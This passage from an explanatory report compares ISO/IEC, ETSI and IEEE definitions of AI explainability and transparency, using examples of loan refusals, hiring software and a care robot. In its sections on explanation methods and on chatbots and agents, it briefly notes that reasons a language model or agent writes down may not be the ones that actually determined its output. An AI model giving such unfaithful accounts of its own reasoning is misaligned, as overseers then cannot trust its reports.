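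The specification also defines two properties for judging an explanation. *Behavioural accuracy* is how well the outcomes predicted from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. The false rule about missed payments predicts the right decision for Ines but the wrong one for Omar. The definition does not set a minimum or specify which cases to test, so a lender that tested the rule only on Ines could report a perfect match.

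Even a perfect match over many cases would not make the rule a rationale. If every customer with two missed payments happened to earn too little for a loan, the rule would correctly predict all of their refusals and would fail only when someone like Omar applied.

*Simulatability* is people's ability to work out the output in their heads by applying the criteria in the information provided. Ines can do this with the formula, which needs only a little arithmetic, and even more easily with the false rule. An explanation that is easier to follow can therefore be less accurate, and a supplier that reports only simulatability leaves out whether its explanations are right. *What is an intelligent system?* similarly recommends evaluating both how easily users understand an explanation and how precisely it describes the mechanisms that produced the result.

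### Choosing an explanation

TS 6254 is mainly a guide to choosing among explanations and the methods that produce them. Its scope clause lists descriptions and guidance but no required level of explainability.

The choice starts with the audience and its purpose. In one of the specification's scenarios, a judge is considering a system that assesses the risk of releasing defendants on bail. To decide whether to use it in upcoming cases, the judge needs to know how it behaves in general, which calls for a global explanation. A local explanation is more useful when the judge wants to know how reliable one defendant's score is. The judge is a legal expert who may know nothing about machine learning, so the specification lists the audience's expertise as a property to consider, along with the explanation's scope, completeness and depth.

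Depth is how much detail the reader gets. The lender could tell Ines only that her missed payments counted against her, give her the points for each factor, or describe how it derived those points from past loans. A deep explanation can still be incomplete if, for example, the letter describes one factor in great detail and omits the other two.

The specification lists six forms of explanation: numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based and interactive. Ines could receive the figures −3 and −1, a bar chart of them, a sentence, or a table of the scoring rules. The lender could also describe an approved applicant who matched her except for one missed payment, or give her an online calculator in which she could change her details. None of these forms guarantees that the content is a rationale, because a lender could also draw a bar chart of an invented rule.

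### Four families of methods

To produce the content, TS 6254 sorts technical methods into four main families.

*Empirical analysis* studies how a system performs in tests. One method is ablation, in which developers remove a component or an input and measure what changes. The lender could rebuild its model without the years at the address and see whether it predicts defaults less well. If the results hardly change, residence adds little overall. This helps a developer but doesn't explain why Ines was refused. It can also mislead if inputs overlap, because the rebuilt model might use income to make up for much of the missing residence data.

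*Post hoc methods* analyse a finished model. The contrastive explanations method, which appears in the specification's list of abbreviations, finds a minimal set of features that is enough to produce the decision and a minimal change that would reverse it. For Ines, the change would probably be one fewer missed payment, although "minimal" depends on how the analyst weighs a missed payment against €20,000 or four years.

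The lender can correct its false rule by searching for sufficient features. An applicant with average income and residence but two missed payments scores 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. The lender could truthfully write that two missed payments are enough for an otherwise average application to be refused. Unlike the original rule, this statement has been checked against the model and does not wrongly imply that Omar would be refused.

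*Inherently interpretable components* need no separate analysis because people can read them directly. TS 6254 distinguishes legible models, meaningful models and models with explicit knowledge. The lender's formula is legible, and so is a short decision tree, where a reader follows a few yes-or-no questions to the result. Nobody could take in a tree with 10,000 branches as a whole, even though its questions are just as simple.

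The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly advises organisations to explore the logic of an inherently interpretable model directly and, if they use a black box, to make sure that their explanation techniques represent the system's behaviour reliably and accurately. Neither ISO/IEC definition includes this requirement for reliability and accuracy.

*Architecture- and task-driven methods* build explainability into the design of a system or the task it performs. One such method is rationale-based processing. In a common version, one component selects part of the input and a second makes a decision using only that part. If a model is given a letter from Ines and the first component passes on two sentences, the rest of the letter cannot have directly influenced the second component. The two sentences are strong evidence of what the second component used, but they do not show why the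 first component chose them or how the second weighed them.

The same family includes "rationale generation as auxiliary output", in which a system produces reasons alongside its decision, such as when a language model writes a paragraph defending its answer. Under the specification's definitions, the paragraph is a rationale only if it identifies causes that affected the answer; otherwise it is at best a justification.

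### What engineers still find missing

Engineers building an explainable system need more detail than either definition provides. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) argues that no universally applicable definition exists. It compares four academic definitions, not the ISO/IEC ones, and combines them into a more detailed one. Under this definition, an explainable system must have some means of producing an explanation of a particular thing, for a particular group, in a particular context and with a particular goal.

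TS 6254 defines explainability only in terms of the audience and the system's behaviour, although its guidance also discusses context and objectives. The explanation a person needs depends on their goal. If Ines wants to qualify next year, she needs to know which changes would help, but to challenge the refusal she needs the full formula and the data the lender used, in case one of the missed payments is an error.

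Leue and colleagues also separate the system that explains from the system it explains. In their example, a smart-home app tells a user that an earlier coffee order failed because the machine was being cleaned. TS 6254 allows this, since it requires only that people be able to comprehend the reasons. ISO/IEC 22989 fits less easily because it calls for the AI system itself to express the reasons.

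The most demanding proposal would make quality part of the definition by requiring an explanation to consist of "provably correct" information that measurably helps its audience understand. This would exclude the lender's false rule, because nobody could derive it from the formula, but the statement about 3 points and 1 point would easily qualify.

The proposed definition would be much harder to satisfy with a neural network. The researchers argue that software systems correspond to models from the ground up, so completely correct explanations of them are possible, though they concede that models of a system's surroundings involve idealisation. For a neural network, the exact model is the full set of parameters, and proving a simple general statement about millions of them may be infeasible. Many post hoc methods are approximations by design, so their results would not count as explanations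 at all under this definition.

The proposal has had little testing. Its case study consists of two imagined situations at a city junction, with no participants. The definition also doesn't specify how to measure understanding. A lender could ask applicants to predict its decisions on slightly altered applications, but it would have to choose the questions and the pass mark itself.

*GFGE* (2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps quality out of the definitions. It defines the explainability of a result as the capacity to construct an account of it for a specified question and audience, and treats whether the recipient understands that account as a separate matter. It warns that such capacities do not guarantee fidelity, causal validity or any benefit to the user, each of which needs separate evaluation.

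This is probably the more workable approach for systems built on neural networks. A supplier could report that its explanations predict 92 per cent of the system's decisions, and a buyer could decide whether that is good enough for refusing loans. TS 6254 already has two suitable terms, behavioural accuracy and simulatability. Its definition of explainability uses neither, so the buyer has to write them into the contract, with a minimum for each and a description of the cases to test.

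## How ISO/IEC standards define transparency

Under ISO/IEC 22989, an AI system is transparent if "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". Holistic AI's *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available* (2023) reproduces this definition. Transparency requires communicating information about the system but, unlike explainability, does not require giving reasons for its results.

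### Two ways to reject an applicant

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for warehouse jobs and uses software to score each one from 0 to 100. Mara scores 41, and the retailer rejects her.

The retailer might tell all applicants in advance that software will score them, who made it, what data it was trained on and how often it made mistakes in tests. But if the software is a neural network, nobody may be able to work out why Mara scored 41. On an ordinary reading of the definitions, this system is transparent but not explainable.

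The retailer might instead use a simple points formula and write to Mara that she lost 35 points for having no forklift licence and 24 for a two-year gap in her employment. If this is accurate, the system is explainable, but it is hardly transparent if the retailer does not disclose that software calculated the points or that the vendor designed the product for office jobs.

The letter would let Mara point out that she does have a forklift licence. She could not object to the retailer using a tool designed for office jobs, because she would not know about it. With the neural network, she could question the choice of tool but not her score.

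The two properties overlap, because a letter giving reasons is also information about the system. The US telecommunications agency separates them in NTIA's *information flow*, where transparency means communicating what a system did and explainability means communicating how it made its decisions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers both in one principle. According to AISG's *Transparency and explainability for AI* (2026), that principle includes enabling affected people to understand and challenge an outcome. The neural network would probably not meet the OECD's principle, although it satisfies the ISO/IEC definition of transparency.

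### What counts as available

ISO and IEC published a separate standard on transparency, ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, in November 2025. Its introduction describes transparency as the property that stakeholders "receive relevant information about the system", but a later clause repeats the phrase "made available" from the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. If the retailer put its documentation on a web page that no applicant opened, the information would be available but applicants would not have received it. The vocabulary standard's wording probably takes precedence, because ISO/IEC 12792 adopts that standard's terms and definitions.

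The definition does not specify which information is "appropriate" or which stakeholders are "relevant". Mara is a stakeholder, since the term covers anyone a decision affects and the vocabulary standard lists "AI subject" among the stakeholder roles. The retailer could still argue that only its recruiters need information about the software.

Calling transparency a property of the system is also odd. If two retailers ran identical software but only one published full documentation and the other published nothing, only the first would have a transparent system. ISO/IEC 12792 partly allows for this by distinguishing organisational transparency, which concerns how an organisation communicates its activities and decisions. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) goes further, arguing that treating transparency as a property of an isolated system leads to "tokenistic disclosures not tied to any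 particular purpose". It proposes starting from the questions that people in particular roles need answered, then checking whether the system and the organisation around it can provide the answers.

### Four levels of information

ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information that someone might disclose about an AI system. SC 42 prepared it with the European committee JTC 21, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged as EN ISO/IEC 12792. National standards bodies had until May 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

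The four levels of the taxonomy are the system's context, the system as a whole, the models inside it and the datasets involved. The table lists some items at each level, with entries the vendor of the retailer's neural network might write.

| Level | Items in the taxonomy | Possible entry for the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices; environmental disclosures | Recruiters no longer read the lowest-scoring half of applications; carbon footprint of scoring 1,000 applications |
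| System | Intended purposes; functional limitations; precluded uses | Ranks applicants for warehouse jobs; unreliable for CVs not written in English; not for management posts |
| Model | Type of technology; features extracted from input data; dependence on other models | Neural network built on another company's language model; uses licences, experience and employment gaps |
| Dataset | Provenance; biases and limitations; data preparation | 40,000 past applications to one retailer; 80 per cent of those hired were men; recruiters labelled each application |

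The dataset entry would alert a buyer to possible discrimination, but the buyer would need test results to find out whether the model marks women down. The taxonomy puts those results under quality and performance at the system level. The model entry would not explain Mara's score, because it lists the features the network can use without showing which ones lowered her score.

The drafters made the taxonomy modular because a product often contains parts from several companies. The hiring vendor can refer to the language model developer's documentation and add entries only for what it built itself. It can also leave out any of the developer's system-level information that it considers irrelevant. The drafters give the example of advice about uses of the language model that the new product does not involve. If the developer had warned against using the model for hiring, that warning would be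 highly relevant, but the vendor would decide whether to pass it on and has a commercial reason not to.

### Reasons to withhold information

A clause on "constraints on transparency disclosures" gives reasons for leaving items out. Releasing source code is inappropriate if it includes proprietary code, a contract may prevent a company from naming a dataset's funder, and revealing what data labellers earned may invade their privacy. Some items do not apply, such as a comparison with similar systems when none exist. Organisations can also weigh the costs and benefits of each item and consider whether disclosing it would do more harm than good to individuals and societies.

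ISO/IEC added the clause fairly late. Its heading is not in the contents list of the draft put to a vote in April 2024, but it appears in the final draft released in May 2025.

These are legitimate concerns, but the organisation that might be embarrassed by a disclosure is usually the one weighing its benefits and drawbacks. The exception for contracts is especially easy to exploit, because a vendor and its data supplier can agree to keep the source of the data confidential and then cite that agreement as the reason for not disclosing it.

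Security is another reason for secrecy. In an annex to its technical specification *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (TS 104 224, 2025), the European standards body ETSI acknowledges that openness can make a system more vulnerable. But it extends to AI a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that an encryption system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. By the same principle, an AI system should be safe to describe in public. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) also compares the two fields and finds common themes in their arguments against transparency, along with some challenges new to AI.

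The analogy works for much of what a hiring vendor might disclose, because publishing the product's purpose, error rates and data sources gives an attacker little help. The comparison is weaker for the scoring rule, which has no separate key to keep secret. If applicants learned that the phrase "stock control" added eight points, many would add it to their CVs, and the score would become less useful. ETSI concedes that methods to keep transparent models from being copied or abused are still under study. It advises that how much to disclose depends on the context, though the assessors of a high-risk system could reasonably expect to see everything.

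### A vocabulary without duties

ISO/IEC 12792 does not require any specific disclosures. Its scope clause describes a classification to "assist" stakeholders with identifying and addressing their transparency needs, and under its usage guidance all four levels only "can be considered". A vendor that described only its product's purpose would not be omitting anything the standard makes compulsory.

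A shared vocabulary is still useful. Google's "Model Cards", IBM's "FactSheets" and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" each follow the company's own design, so a buyer comparing products may find that "limitations" means test failures in one and unsuitable uses in another. With the taxonomy, the buyer can require every bidder to complete the same items under the same definitions. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British website on AI standards, the standard was originally going to have annexes with similar forms for different audiences. The published version includes an annex with examples of templates. ISO/IEC charge 181 Swiss francs for the standard, so a job applicant who wanted to check what an item meant might have to pay.

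### Seven documents compared

How far the existing documents agree on transparency was the subject of a study by seven authors from German companies and research institutes. Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, compared the following:

- the EU expert group's ethics guidelines (2019)
- the AI Act (2024)
- ISO/IEC 22989
- the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems (2022)
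- VDE SPEC 90012, a German specification for describing how trustworthy an AI system is (2022)
- a guideline for designing trustworthy AI from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS
- IEEE 7000, a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design (2021)

The researchers drew up 24 criteria, each beginning "Does the document distinctly…". One is whether the document defines transparency or a closely related concept. The others cover the stage of a system's life at which transparency applies, the information involved and the audience. At least two of the researchers assessed each document and answered "yes", "no" or "unclear". They took disagreements to the wider group, where at least five people had to take part in the decision. If the group could not fully agree, it recorded "unclear".

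They found that no two documents had completely compatible conceptions of transparency. This is unsurprising given 24 criteria and documents as different as a law, a vocabulary and a process for engineers, so the specific gaps are more informative than the overall result.

All seven documents treat transparency as dependent on the audience, and they consistently include end users. Only four name testing or auditing organisations as an audience, and only two, the AI Act and VDE SPEC 90012, specifically address regulators and public authorities. ISO/IEC 22989 is the only one that does not name, as a separate group, people who are affected by a system but do not use it, such as job candidates. Unlike most of the others, it also does not require disclosure that a system uses AI.

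This is consistent with the standard's broad definition of a stakeholder. To pass the test, a document had to identify affected non-users as an audience with their own information needs, and a general definition that happens to include them is not enough. Mara therefore counts as a stakeholder under the vocabulary standard, but the standard does not indicate what anyone should tell her.

Genovesi and colleagues call their work a pilot study and acknowledge that it required interpretation, since many documents only imply their criteria through the measures they propose. Their reference list dates ISO/IEC 22989 to April 2021, more than a year before that standard was published, so they may have assessed a draft. The study also predates the publication of ISO/IEC 12792, and the researchers left its 2024 draft for future work. The finished ISO/IEC 12792 has a clause on stakeholder roles and separate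 headings for labour and consumer concerns, so they might have rated its treatment of audiences above that of ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard.

Unlike the ISO/IEC documents, VDE SPEC 90012 describes the degree to which a product fulfils a value. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, breaks each value into criteria, indicators and observables. For transparency, a criterion might be the documentation of training data, an indicator might be whether the vendor records where the data came from, and the observables would be the possible findings, from no record to a complete one. The specification sets no minimum, but a buyer can set a target and compare products against it. IEEE also grades transparency, but its levels depend on the audience.

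### ETSI's "explicability"

ETSI's specification also defines "explicability", as the property of an action "to be able to be accounted for or understood". ETSI says it prefers this word because "explainability" is not commonly accepted in UK English. It calls the two words interchangeable but also reproduces the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of explainability. That definition is narrower, because an action can be accounted for without naming the factors behind a result, for example by recording which component carried it out.

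Much of what ETSI means by explicability is record-keeping. "Static explicability" is documentation that lets a lay person understand the system's purpose, main data flows and processing steps. "Run time explicability" is a service that collects evidence about the system's actions while it operates. A statement of the training data's origin therefore counts as transparency under ISO/IEC 12792 and as static explicability under ETSI's specification.

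ETSI's specification defines transparency as being "open to inspection with no hidden properties". As worded, this is much stricter than making "appropriate" information available. However, ETSI notes that it does not intend its requirements to affect intellectual property protections, so a vendor could still keep a proprietary scoring rule hidden. ETSI also notes that computer scientists often use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense, for a process that runs without the user noticing.

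ETSI's 2023 report on the same subject offered "advice" on documenting a system's purpose, and the 2025 specification turned this into "requirements". The documentation must state the system's purpose, where each data source comes from, what role it plays and who is liable for correcting errors. A description of how the designer checked data quality, including bias, is "strongly recommended" but not required.

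That weakens one of ETSI's own examples, in which software filters job candidates by a personal characteristic. The specification claims that its requirements will reveal such filtering, and they would if the vendor admitted to it in the statement of purpose. But if a network had learned from past hiring decisions to mark women down, without anyone intending it, the vendor could truthfully complete every mandatory item without revealing the discrimination.

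### What a developer would disclose

For the hiring vendor, the two transparency documents differ as follows.

| Information | ISO/IEC 12792 | ETSI TS 104 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | Optional item | Required |
| Origin of the data | Optional item | Required |
| Bias in the data | Optional item | Strongly recommended |
| Accuracy | Optional item | Required, including publication |
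| Who is liable for errors | No heading of its own | Required |
| Labour and environmental effects | Optional items | Not included |

A vendor that already publishes detailed documentation would have to change little beyond some headings to follow either document. A vendor that wants to disclose as little as possible would find the two very different, because ETSI's specification requires it to document several things that the ISO/IEC taxonomy leaves optional. The one-line definitions of transparency account for little of this difference, since both let a vendor withhold information.

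Even a firm requirement can leave the vendor a useful choice. ETSI requires it to publish an accuracy measure and the level the system should reach, but only recommends using precision and recall. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 applicants are suitable, and the software shortlists 100 people, of whom 90 are suitable. Then

precision = 90 / 100 = 90 per cent

recall = 90 / 200 = 45 per cent

The software accepts 90 of the 200 suitable applicants and rejects 1,790 of the 1,800 unsuitable ones, so it is right about 1,880 of the 2,000, or 94 per cent. The vendor could satisfy the requirement by publishing that figure alone, even though the software rejects 110 of the 200 suitable applicants.

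Neither document guarantees that this information reaches Mara. ETSI specifies what the documentation must contain but does not require anyone to give it to job applicants, and ISO/IEC 12792 leaves the choice of audience open. The AI Act has its own transparency duties, but a retailer that wanted to go further could contractually require the vendor to supply the taxonomy's items on functional limitations and data biases, along with precision and recall, in a form that the retailer would send to every applicant before the closing date.

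## How IEEE grades the transparency of a system

IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5, each written so that an assessor can test whether a system reaches it. ISO/IEC 12792, by contrast, gives vendors a common list of things to disclose but no way to score the result. IEEE (2022) published IEEE 7001 in March and lets anyone read it for free. The standard covers vehicles and care robots as well as software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis systems.

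The wordings below come from two drafts of the standard. Several of its drafters describe the June 2020 draft in an open paper, *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021). *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) uses the August 2021 draft. It reports that the published text has no significant changes in the parts it used, which include the definition of transparency and the levels for users.

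### Honest, causal and meaningful

The 2020 draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from an autonomous system "or its designers" to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction "meaningful to the stakeholder". By August 2021 the drafters had replaced "honest" with "truthful". The change probably matters little, because Winfield and colleagues had already taken "honest" to exclude both false and deceptive information.

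These conditions are stricter than those in the ISO/IEC definition of transparency, and in some ways closer to ISO/IEC's definitions of explainability.

| Does the information have to be... | ISO/IEC 22989, transparency | ISO/IEC 22989, explainability | TS 6254, explainability | IEEE 7001 drafts, transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true of the system? | Not stated | In effect, since the factors must have influenced the result | Only if it is a rationale | Yes |
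| about causes? | No | Yes | Only if it is a rationale | Relevant to them |
| understandable? | No | Yes, to "humans" | Yes, to a given audience | Yes, to the stakeholder |

Mara's retailer could satisfy ISO/IEC 22989 with general facts about its hiring software. Under the IEEE definition, it would also need to give her information relevant to the causes of her score of 41. But "relevant to the causes" is loose enough that the retailer could argue the origin of the training data is relevant to every score the software produces.

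The 2020 draft defines explainability as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making processes are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". This makes explainability the part of transparency that serves people without technical training. ISO/IEC treat the two as separate properties, and TS 6254 allows a system to be explainable only to data scientists. Such a system would not be explainable under the IEEE draft, so a supplier using both vocabularies has to check who an explanation is for.

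### Five audiences, each with its own scale

The drafters rejected a single score because people need different things from the same machine. They wrote separate scales for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The published standard redefines the last group as expert advisers in administrative actions or litigation, according to IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

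It is not always obvious which scale applies. The 2021 draft counts anyone who even briefly interacts with a system as a user. An appendix to the standard applies the user levels to loan applicants, so Ines is a user. Mara probably is too, although she never interacted with the software that scored her. If an assessor classed her as a member of the public instead, she would have no claim to reasons for her score, because the public scale starts with the machine identifying itself and goes on to warnings about the data it collects.

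The table gives the levels for two groups, in the shortened form that Winfield and colleagues wrote for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
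| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Undefined in 2020; by 2021, a continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs and context | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Suppose a care robot knocks over Edith, who lives alone. At level 1, the investigator has a recording of the robot driving into her. At level 2, the log shows that its distance sensor detected something half a metre ahead and that the motors kept running. At level 3, the investigator can see that the robot had decided to carry on to the kitchen. At level 4, the investigator can see that it did so because it had classified Edith's dressing gown as a curtain. Level 5 makes the log easier to read but adds no new facts. The step from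 level 3 to level 4 matters most here because it explains the robot's decision. The IEEE Standards Association makes the same point about driverless cars, whose simple data recorders showed what went wrong in a crash but not why.

For Edith herself, the manual might state that the robot stops when someone stands in front of it, and a simulation would show her this. The level 3 function lets her get answers about something the robot has just done. The level 4 function lets her ask what it would do if she fell, so she can decide beforehand whether to rely on it.

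The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The levels for users are not cumulative, and a manufacturer can offer the simulation instead of the manual, so a robot with "level 4 transparency for users" may not come with a manual.

The drafters had to choose between levels that good systems of the day could already reach and levels that would push designers to do more. They set level 1 at ordinary good practice and made the higher levels progressively harder, with some requirements relying on techniques that researchers were still developing. On the investigators' scale, level 3 requires the log to follow an existing standard. Winfield and colleagues note that in 2021 there was such a standard for cars but none for robots in general. Because the levels are cumulative, most robots could not have got past level 2, however good their logs were.

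### Assessing a toy robot

The standard can be used for a System Transparency Assessment, which finds the levels that an existing system reaches, or a System Transparency Specification, which sets the levels that a planned system should reach. Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the assessment on RoboTED, a fictional internet-connected teddy bear with a chatbot, face recognition, cameras for eyes and motorised limbs.

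For each group, the assessor checks whether the feature or document that each level requires is demonstrably there. The last column of the table below lists what RoboTED would need to move up one level. Its entries for the public, certifiers and lawyers are based on the second worked example in the same paper.

| Group | Level | Evidence | Needed for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents, covering risks such as addiction and over-trust; an interactive online guide for parents and children | A "why did you just do that?" function |
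| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes | Cues showing where the sensors are; public information on what data it stores |
| Certifiers | 2 | A toy-safety certificate; descriptions of the system and of how the maker validated it | A high-level model or simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log | A standard log format that includes high-level decisions |
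| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment they can consult | Processes of ethical governance |

The right-hand column is useful to a buyer because it lists the missing features behind a low score. Averaging the levels would be misleading, because the mean of the highest level in each group, 1.8, hides that RoboTED does worst for bystanders. Level 1 does not require anyone to tell a visiting child's parents that the bear's eyes are cameras, which they would probably want to know.

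Two of the scores would need a closer look in a real assessment. The original RoboTED had no data log, and its designers' risk assessment found that this made accidents almost impossible to investigate. The score of 2 is based on the assumption that they have since added one. The evidence for lawyers includes no certificate of quality management, although in the paper's other example such a certificate meets level 1 for this group. If that scale is cumulative, as most of them are, RoboTED does not yet meet the level 2 it was given.

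A system complies with the draft standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A maker that supplied only a manual could therefore call its robot compliant. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to state compliance alone and want makers to report the system's level for every group.

### Specifying a target

The second example is nextVac, a fictional company that plans a vacuum cleaner robot for hospitals and care homes. Before designing the robot, it sets transparency targets of levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers, who would get complete audit trails of the company's ethical and quality processes.

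The company also has to explain why it is not aiming for a higher level of transparency. It chooses not to record the reasons for the robot's decisions because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. That argument is sensible for a vacuum cleaner, and once it is in writing, a hospital can challenge it if a later model does learn.

The standard does not specify which level is enough. The drafters advise choosing levels through an ethical risk assessment, for example under the British standard BS 8611, and expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels than others. The developer usually carries out that assessment, so a buyer who disagrees with the result has to write its own target levels into the contract.

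### Harder is not always more useful

The standard ranks its levels by how hard they are to provide, with each successive level "typically more challenging" than the last. A buyer could easily mistake this for a ranking of how much each level benefits users.

In late 2021, Schor and colleagues asked designers about the user levels, surveying 40 and interviewing 22. They showed each interviewee one level, from 1 to 3, and one of two scenarios from the standard's appendices, about either a video site that moderates content or a company that scores loan applicants. The standard recommends levels 1 to 3 for both scenarios. Four interviewees found the level they saw appropriate, 11 found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not.

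Their objections were mostly practical. One saw no point in building a simulator for loan applicants. Another thought information without next steps would only frustrate rejected applicants. Ines would probably agree, since a general guide to credit scoring would not tell her how to qualify.

The survey answers do not support the ranking by difficulty either. Of the 32 designers who rated level 2, 16 called it difficult, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4. Only levels 1 and 5 fit the ranking, with six of 32 designers calling level 1 difficult and 26 of 32 calling level 5 difficult.

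The sample was small, mostly European and drawn largely from the lead researcher's own networks. The researchers also asked designers, not users, what would be useful to users. The study is better evidence on whether the levels are as testable as IEEE intends. Over half of the interviewees thought the levels gave too little information to implement. One engineer asked himself whether he had provided "accessible information", as level 1 requires, and concluded that he couldn't answer without knowing who the users were and what they needed to know. For the same reason, two assessors could disagree about whether a system meets level 1.

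### Checking an explanation for truth

The definition requires truthful information, but the test for each level is whether a feature is present. An assessor can press a robot's "why" button and confirm that it gives an explanation. The short definitions of the levels include no method for checking whether the explanation is true.

Ines's lender could add such a button to its website and have it reply with the false rule about two missed payments. Having the button would make the lender appear to reach level 3, but the reply would fail the definition of transparency. An assessor would discover this only by comparing the reply with the formula or with other decisions.

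The drafters debated whether an explanation was desirable at all, since it is the system's own interpretation and may introduce errors or bias that a plain log would not. Their scheme offers a partial remedy. If a robot also reaches level 4 for investigators, the assessor can compare what it told Edith with the reason in its log. This works well for a robot that follows written rules, but less well for a neural network if the same component writes both the explanation and the log entry, because the two would then agree even when both were wrong.

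The "what would you do if...?" function is easier to check. If the robot tells Edith it would phone her daughter after a fall, an assessor can stage a fall and see whether it makes the call.

Users can sometimes check a system's output themselves. Leue and colleagues imagine a traffic system that sends an ambulance driver a route through a junction, along with live pictures of the junction, so the driver can see whether the way is clear.

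### Chatbots and agents

The standard covers chatbots, but its user levels suit large language models poorly. The "why" and "what if" functions rank so high because they were beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021. A language model answers both kinds of question without its developer adding anything. If the assessor checks only that these functions are present, nearly every chatbot reaches level 4, and the scale no longer distinguishes a system that can account for its behaviour from one that merely produces plausible text.

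The lower levels may now be harder to meet than the higher ones. A manual can cover a vacuum cleaner's handful of behaviours, but nobody could write an equally complete one for an agent that reads email, searches the web and runs programs, because the agent's behaviour depends on what it is asked to do and what it finds.

The investigators' scale suits agents better, because a developer can record every instruction an agent receives, every action it takes and the plan it wrote beforehand, which is roughly what levels 2 and 3 require. At level 4, the explanation may again be untrue, because the reasons an agent writes down may not be the ones that determined what it did.

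People may also want information about generative AI that the user levels leave out. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) uses a scenario in which a policymaker asks a chatbot about transparency standards and then asks for more information about the answer. One option is a statement of limits, which warns against using the system in place of legal advice. The study also covers public documentation, independent audits and reports on social and environmental impact. IEEE 7001 includes some of this, such as the origin of training data, but on the scale for certifiers rather than the one for users.

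The drafters meant the standard as an "umbrella" and hoped others would write versions for particular fields, such as vehicles or healthcare. A version for language models could replace "has a 'why' function" with a test of how often that function's answers are right.

### Other IEEE documents

IEEE 7000 (2021) describes a process for identifying the human and social values that matter for a product and addressing them during design. I-Connect007's *IEEE Launches New Standard to Address Ethical Concerns During Systems Design* reports that organisations can apply it from the time they first explore a concept. According to the catalogue entry for the international edition (ISO, 2022), IEEE 7000 gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to respect those values. A company could use IEEE 7000 to learn that hospital patients fear unexplained movements, and then use IEEE 7001 to turn that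 finding into a target level of transparency.

IEEE 2894 (2024) is a guide, the least binding kind of IEEE document. It offers a framework for explainable AI that categorizes the techniques, describes where people need them and discusses how to evaluate them. A separate project, P2976, aims to set the requirements a system must meet before anyone may call it explainable, and to distinguish partial from full explainability, a distinction that neither ISO/IEC definition makes.

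IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, has its own transparency criteria. IEEE (2022) published the top tier of these in an *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency*, which carries a disclaimer that it is not an IEEE standard. The specification defines ethical transparency as "a contextual set of values pertaining to transparency" together with satisfying a framework of expectations, such as preserving people's autonomy. The first part of this definition is circular, and the second, like ISO/IEC's definition of trustworthiness, does not specify whose expectations must be met.

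The detailed criteria list six "drivers" that support transparency, including sound governance, clear operation and awareness that one is dealing with a machine. Three "inhibitors" work against it: concealing side effects, disclosing the bare minimum for fear of liability, and protecting trade secrets. ISO/IEC 12792 accepts proprietary code as a reason to withhold information, whereas a CertifAIEd assessor has to consider whether secrecy has gone too far.

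Some of the requirements go well beyond providing information. Users must be able to opt out of the system and challenge its decisions effectively, and neither right appears in the IEEE 7001 levels for users. Mara could do more with those two rights than with an interactive simulation. Other requirements, such as avoiding discrimination and designing the system to behave predictably in various environments, fit the term "transparency" only loosely, since a system could fail either one even if its maker disclosed everything about it.

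CertifAIEd assessors score the evidence from 1 to 5, and 3 is the usual pass mark. These scores are unrelated to the levels in IEEE 7001. A 3 under CertifAIEd means that the evidence meets the baseline requirements, while level 3 for users under IEEE 7001 means that the system can answer "why did you just do that?" A rating of "transparency: 3" in a brochure is therefore ambiguous unless the brochure names the scheme.

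### Who has used IEEE 7001

Few uses of the standard are documented, and most are academic. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) aligns its concept of transparency with the IEEE definition and applies it both to the machine's workings and to the human decisions made during a system's development. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the standard's two processes in a review of ways to assess such systems. The best-known worked examples are still of two fictional products, a teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner, and published assessments of real products are hard to find.

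Companies may use the standard privately, but interviews by Schor and colleagues give little reason to think many do. Eighteen of the 22 designers used no standards for the parts of a system that users see, and ten did not seem to know what an official standard was. IEEE had not yet published the final text at the time, so the designers could hardly have adopted it. But several already relied on other published guidance, such as design advice from the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group. This suggests that a free standard with good examples could reach them.

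## What the EU AI Act requires and what legal effect standards have

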